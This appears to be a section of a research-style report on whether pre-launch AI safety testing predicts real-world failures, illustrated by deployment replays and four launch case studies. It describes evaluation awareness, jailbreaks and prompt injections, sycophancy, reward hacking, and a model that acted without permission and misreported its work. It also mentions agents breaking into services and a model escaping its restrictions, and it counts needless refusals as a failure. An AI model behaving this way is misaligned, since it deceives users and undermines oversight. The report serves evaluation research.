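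OpenAI also developed the models, ran the simulation and supplied the grader. Using the same grader before and after launch makes the comparison consistent, but it means the forecast predicts what the grader will flag. If the grader misses a kind of failure, the forecast can match the measured outcome exactly while that failure harms users. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the study, and an outsider would need access to private conversations to do so in full.

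### Whether the model notices the test

A forecast can also fail because the model behaves better in tests than in use. A model may change its behaviour if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the resulting error.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways for GPT-5.2. They showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched the model's private reasoning for statements that somebody was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for any thoughts about how its developers oversee or grade it.

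| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming against the developer | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
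| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Replays look like real use on all three measures. The conventional tests were easy to recognise, mostly from their format, such as exam questions. But as the last row shows, a model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested while it works. The 26.8% comes mainly from one test, in which the model mentioned being tested 44% of the time, and the model never mentioned it in eight of the 15 scheming tests.

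These figures cover only one model, and a model could notice a test without writing it down. They also don't show how much noticing a test changed the model's behaviour. A red team can still use the first measure. The pharmacy could mix its test conversations with real ones, remove the names and ask a model to identify the tests. If the model finds nearly all of them, the pharmacists should rewrite them with the typing errors, missing details and changes of subject that appear in real parents' messages.

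### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent's next step depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of its own employees' work with coding agents.

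The imitation improved greatly when this model could see the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Williams and colleagues showed a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated. At first, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the extra information, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 was both the imitator and the judge, so a different judge might notice more.

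### A version with public data

Outsiders can replay WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

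Sheahan and Carroll, who also work at OpenAI, repeated this with five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Testing with WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. Most WildChat conversations are short, and people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks.

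The public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages and used an OpenAI model to judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment in invented scenarios. The two rankings of those models agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This may be because both methods measure how likely a model is to do something seriously wrong. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less impressive explanation, that common faults such as invented facts dominate both scores.

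### A replay for the pharmacy

The pharmacy could use deployment simulation when its provider offers a new model. With customers' permission and their names removed, the team takes 3,000 recent conversations, cuts each one off after a customer's message and has the new model reply in the test copy. The team should do the same with the current model, because that model's real answers are already on file. The numbers below are invented.

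| Answers | Confirmed failures in 3,000 |
|---|---|
| Current model, original answers | 30 |
| Current model, replayed | 10 |
| New model, replayed | 12 |

The current model failed 30 times in real use but only 12 times in the test copy, the same number as the new model. The copy must therefore differ from the real service, perhaps because it has newer leaflets. Comparing the new model's 12 failures in the copy with the 30 in real use would wrongly suggest a large improvement. The team has to find the difference between the copy and the real service before it can forecast anything, and so far it has no evidence that the new model is safer.

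Recent conversations are the best to replay. At OpenAI, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. For the pharmacy, conversations from July would contain few of the questions parents ask in the cold season. A replay also covers only one reply, so it can't show what a parent would do next.

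### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a million replays will contain it is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A 95% chance would take about 30 million replays. For such failures, OpenAI still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests.

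Red teaming can also help choose which conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for the selection, as in the calculation with two groups of 500 at the beginning of this section. The pharmacists know from their campaigns that questions about children who take two medicines are a weak point, so the team could replay every such conversation from the past year and only a sample of the rest. But if a new model can do something no earlier model could, such as read a photograph of a medicine bottle, old conversations will contain few attempts at it.

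Li and colleagues add that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm when the possible harm has no upper limit, because a failure too rare to appear in any sample could still outweigh all the others. The pharmacy's program that compares ingredients limits the harm however rarely the model would have caused it, so it doesn't depend on such a forecast.

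## What past launches show about the tests that preceded them

A failure after launch calls for a new test if nobody tested for it, or a better test if an existing one missed it. If testers found the problem and the developer released the product anyway, more testing would not have prevented it. Outsiders seldom learn which of these happened, but developers and journalists have published enough about three launches and one cancelled launch to attempt an answer.

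### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. The company ran safety tests and stored tests of mathematics, coding and personality, and the stored tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched the update. None of the tests it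 used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests also measured those ratings. A model trained to please people will score well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. It also suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone caused the problem together.

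Red teaming might not have helped either. OpenAI reserved it for frontier models and risky new kinds of products. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but in this case ordinary users came to harm.

Formal tests therefore did not cover the flattery, but some staff had partly noticed the problem and OpenAI overruled them. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) considers overruling them the biggest mistake. He was commenting on OpenAI's own account, so his post is not independent evidence of what happened. OpenAI agrees with him, and now says it will block launches over such doubts even when the measurements look good.

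One case is weak support for that policy, though the policy may be right. GPT-4o received five major updates in its first year, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its staff felt the same unease about an update that turned out fine. If they felt it every time, their doubts in April didn't help predict that update's failure.

### Prompt injections against Atlas

When OpenAI launched the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had done "extensive red-teaming", trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added several layers of protection. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem in the same post, which Fortune (2025) quoted that month. Several security researchers then showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate the browser's agent, as Fortune (2025) reported in December.

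OpenAI thus knew about this kind of failure and accepted the risk. It is less clear whether its testers had found these particular injections. Either OpenAI released a product with known vulnerabilities, or outsiders soon found attacks that an extensive campaign had missed. OpenAI says its automated attacker later found strategies that its human testers had missed.

Buyers had little information about prompt injection risks when ChatGPT Atlas launched. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that the launch post mostly referred readers to a July system card for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

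Stuckey's warning was correct, but it would have been correct for any AI browser, and by December OpenAI was saying that some of these attacks will probably never go away. Such a general warning can't help anyone decide which version to release. An attack success rate, or the hours an expert needs for a first successful attack, would have been more useful. The demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often criminals use it.

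### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later because of US export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut everyone out. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

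The case is relevant to testing because the researchers bypassed safeguards that Anthropic and others had attacked at length before launch. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, with added filters that send requests about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
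|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | 20 hours | No success |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Exploited one browser flaw |
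| UK AI Security Institute | The final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, later for some tasks with several steps |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns, with the option of going back after a block | 5.4% success on mostly simple tasks, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the narrower ones in the table made it likely that others would turn up after launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said on launch day that even universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to prevent completely. The institute was still testing then and working to extend its attack. So the tests had revealed this kind of failure, and Anthropic had accepted it. Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements on the suspension whether any tester had already found the method that the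 Amazon researchers used.

Anthropic also disputes that the bypass was serious. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, mentions a few minor flaws that were already known. The later account also mentions the demonstration code, but reports that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Fable 5's filters deliberately block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and in Anthropic's view the bypass reached only requests within that margin.

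Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It says that the order gave no specific reasons, and that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, considers both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an outside account, confirms that the order came from the Department of Commerce and that the models were back about three weeks later. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed a separate jailbreak shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The number of serious safeguard failures in Fable 5's first days could therefore be zero, one or two, depending on whose definition is used.

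Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The blocking rate is weak evidence of how well the filter would work against new techniques.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, which stayed unreleased

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

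In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave false accounts of what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model had improved in other respects, and OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent on difficult tasks and keeping it within its limits. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work.

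This time the testers saw a problem and the company acted on it. In 2025, OpenAI had weighed a vague concern against good measurements, but here the measurements were bad too, which probably made the decision easier. Other pressures may have contributed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a different model had got round its internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for slower development. The press accounts all draw on the Journal's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

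Nobody can check whether the tests were right, because the public never used the model. It might have deceived thousands of customers or behaved much as its predecessor did. If OpenAI later releases a repaired version that stays within its limits, that could mean the repair worked or that the original problem would rarely have appeared in real use.

### Why the cases don't add up to a success rate

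The four cases can't show how well warnings predict failures, even if tests gave some warning in each, because a tester who objected to every launch would have the same record. To judge the warnings, we also need to know how often testers warned about launches that went well and how often they gave no warning before a failure. The four cases fill only two of the six cells below.

| | Public failure afterwards | No public failure |
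|---|---|---|
| Some warning, released anyway | GPT-4o, Atlas, Fable 5 | Launches that seldom make news |
| Warning, then repaired or withheld | Repairs that didn't work | GPT-6.1 Astra, and repairs that worked |
| No warning | Failures that were untested or missed | Most uneventful launches |

Repairs distort the count further. Suppose several products have 40 serious faults in total before launch. Testers find 32 (80%), and developers repair 28 of those. The four unrepaired faults and the eight that testers missed reach users. If half of each group become public, outsiders see six failures, two of which testers had found. They may conclude that testing catches a third of serious faults, when it caught 80%.

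More generally, if testers find a share s of all faults, and developers repair a share r of those, the share of faults reaching users that testers had found is:

s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)]

With s = 0.8 and r = 0.875, testers had already found one third of the public failures. If developers repaired everything the testers found, that share would fall to zero even though the testing was just as good, because the only public failures would be those the testers had missed.

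Partial fixes are even harder to count. Before launch, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with most of this by editing the instructions the model receives on Claude.ai. If the model now answers well there, an outsider may think the finding was a false alarm. But a company that builds a chatbot on the same model writes its own instructions and may still encounter the problem.

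Public failures are also a selected sample, because failures that users can't recognise, or that occur in products with few users, rarely become public. Anyone could recognise GPT-4o's flattery, and it reached so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. The pharmacy's Urdu-speaking customers might receive wrong doses for months before a journalist heard about it.

The tests are difficult to compare. OpenAI said that GPT-4o's results "generally looked good" and that Atlas had extensive red teaming, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet a standard that the press accounts don't define. Anthropic published much more about Fable 5, but its six sets of attackers tested at least four different targets. The UK institute warned that the time it needed could not be compared with the times from its tests of other models' safeguards. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, have compared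 system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability (Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Such comparisons can show which developers disclose enough to be checked, but they can't show whose tests predict failures.

Official assessments, such as the NIST publication by Rao and colleagues, give reasons to expect a gap between test results and real use but do not measure it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that real use helps it spot subtle changes, such as changes in tone, that its tests may miss.

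### A study that would settle more

A better study would start before the outcomes exist. For every release in a given period, the developer would forecast how often each kind of failure will occur in the exact version users will get, after the last repair, and deposit the forecasts with an outsider. The study would include minor updates, since GPT-4o's flattery followed an update that OpenAI had expected to be fairly subtle. It would also list cancelled releases, to show how many forecasts could not be checked. Deployment simulation already does part of this, but OpenAI runs and grades it alone.

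Testers' hunches can be forecasts too, if the testers put numbers on them. Before each update, a tester could state the probability that the company will withdraw it within a month. A standard way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which averages the following over all updates, with lower scores being better:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the company withdraws the update and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the company withdraws one update in 20. Someone who says 5% every time scores 0.048. A tester who says 30% before the bad update and three others, and 2% before the remaining 16, scores 0.038, so her warnings are useful. If she says 30% before the bad update and nine others, and 2% before the rest, she scores 0.065, and the company would do better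 to ignore her. OpenAI could have used this method to decide how much weight to give its staff's doubts.

The study has to fix its categories in advance, or people will argue about them afterwards, as they did about Fable 5. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Even a good scale will leave some cases open because, as Anthropic notes, only the context and the authorisation distinguish a hired security tester from a criminal. A grader who sees only the conversation often can't know either, so the study needs a category for undecided cases. It also needs one for failures nobody had listed.

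After launch, the same graders would apply the same rules to a random sample of real conversations. Mixing these with test conversations and removing the dates would keep graders from knowing which kind they were reading. A random sample contains too few deliberate attacks, so the same team could attack the public version for as many hours as it did before launch. This would at least separate changes in the product from changes in the attackers.

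A randomised comparison could help estimate how often some faults repaired before launch would otherwise have occurred. Teams usually find more minor faults than they can repair before a release. They could choose at random which harmless faults, such as clumsy wording or needless questions, to repair first, then measure how often the unrepaired ones occurred in real use. This would show whether faults that look common in tests are also common among users. The experiment would have to exclude dangerous faults, so its results might not apply to the failures that matter most.

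Outsiders would have to choose the sample and publish the results, whatever they were. Voluntary access could bias the study, because developers might leave out the models they are most worried about. Anthropic has already kept one newer Claude model out of the UK institute's pre-release tests, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports. Developers would therefore have to commit, before anyone knew the test results, to including every release.

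Measuring the share of serious faults that tests find would also require many releases. If the true share is about 80%, researchers need roughly 60 independent faults to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. A single company may take years to accumulate that many, so several would have to pool their results under the same definitions.

The pharmacy can do a small version of this on its own. Before releasing version 9, the team writes down how many failures it expects in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. A month later, pharmacists who haven't seen the forecasts grade a random sample of 1,000 conversations. The numbers in this example are invented.

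| Kind of failure | Forecast, with 90% range | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 3 (1–6) | 4 |
| Dangerous combination of medicines missed | 1 (0–2) | 1 |
| Needless refusal | 20 (13–28) | 38 |
| Anything else | 2 (0–4) | 6 |

The forecast for wrong doses looks accurate, but the sample is too small to show much. If the true rate were six in 1,000, twice the forecast, the count would still fall within the range about 60% of the time. The forecast for needless refusals was clearly too low. The pharmacists read those conversations and find that many customers misspelled the name of a medicine, which never happens in the everyday test questions. Four of the six failures under "anything else" come from people who asked about medicine for a dog. The team adds a row for pets to the forecast for version 10.
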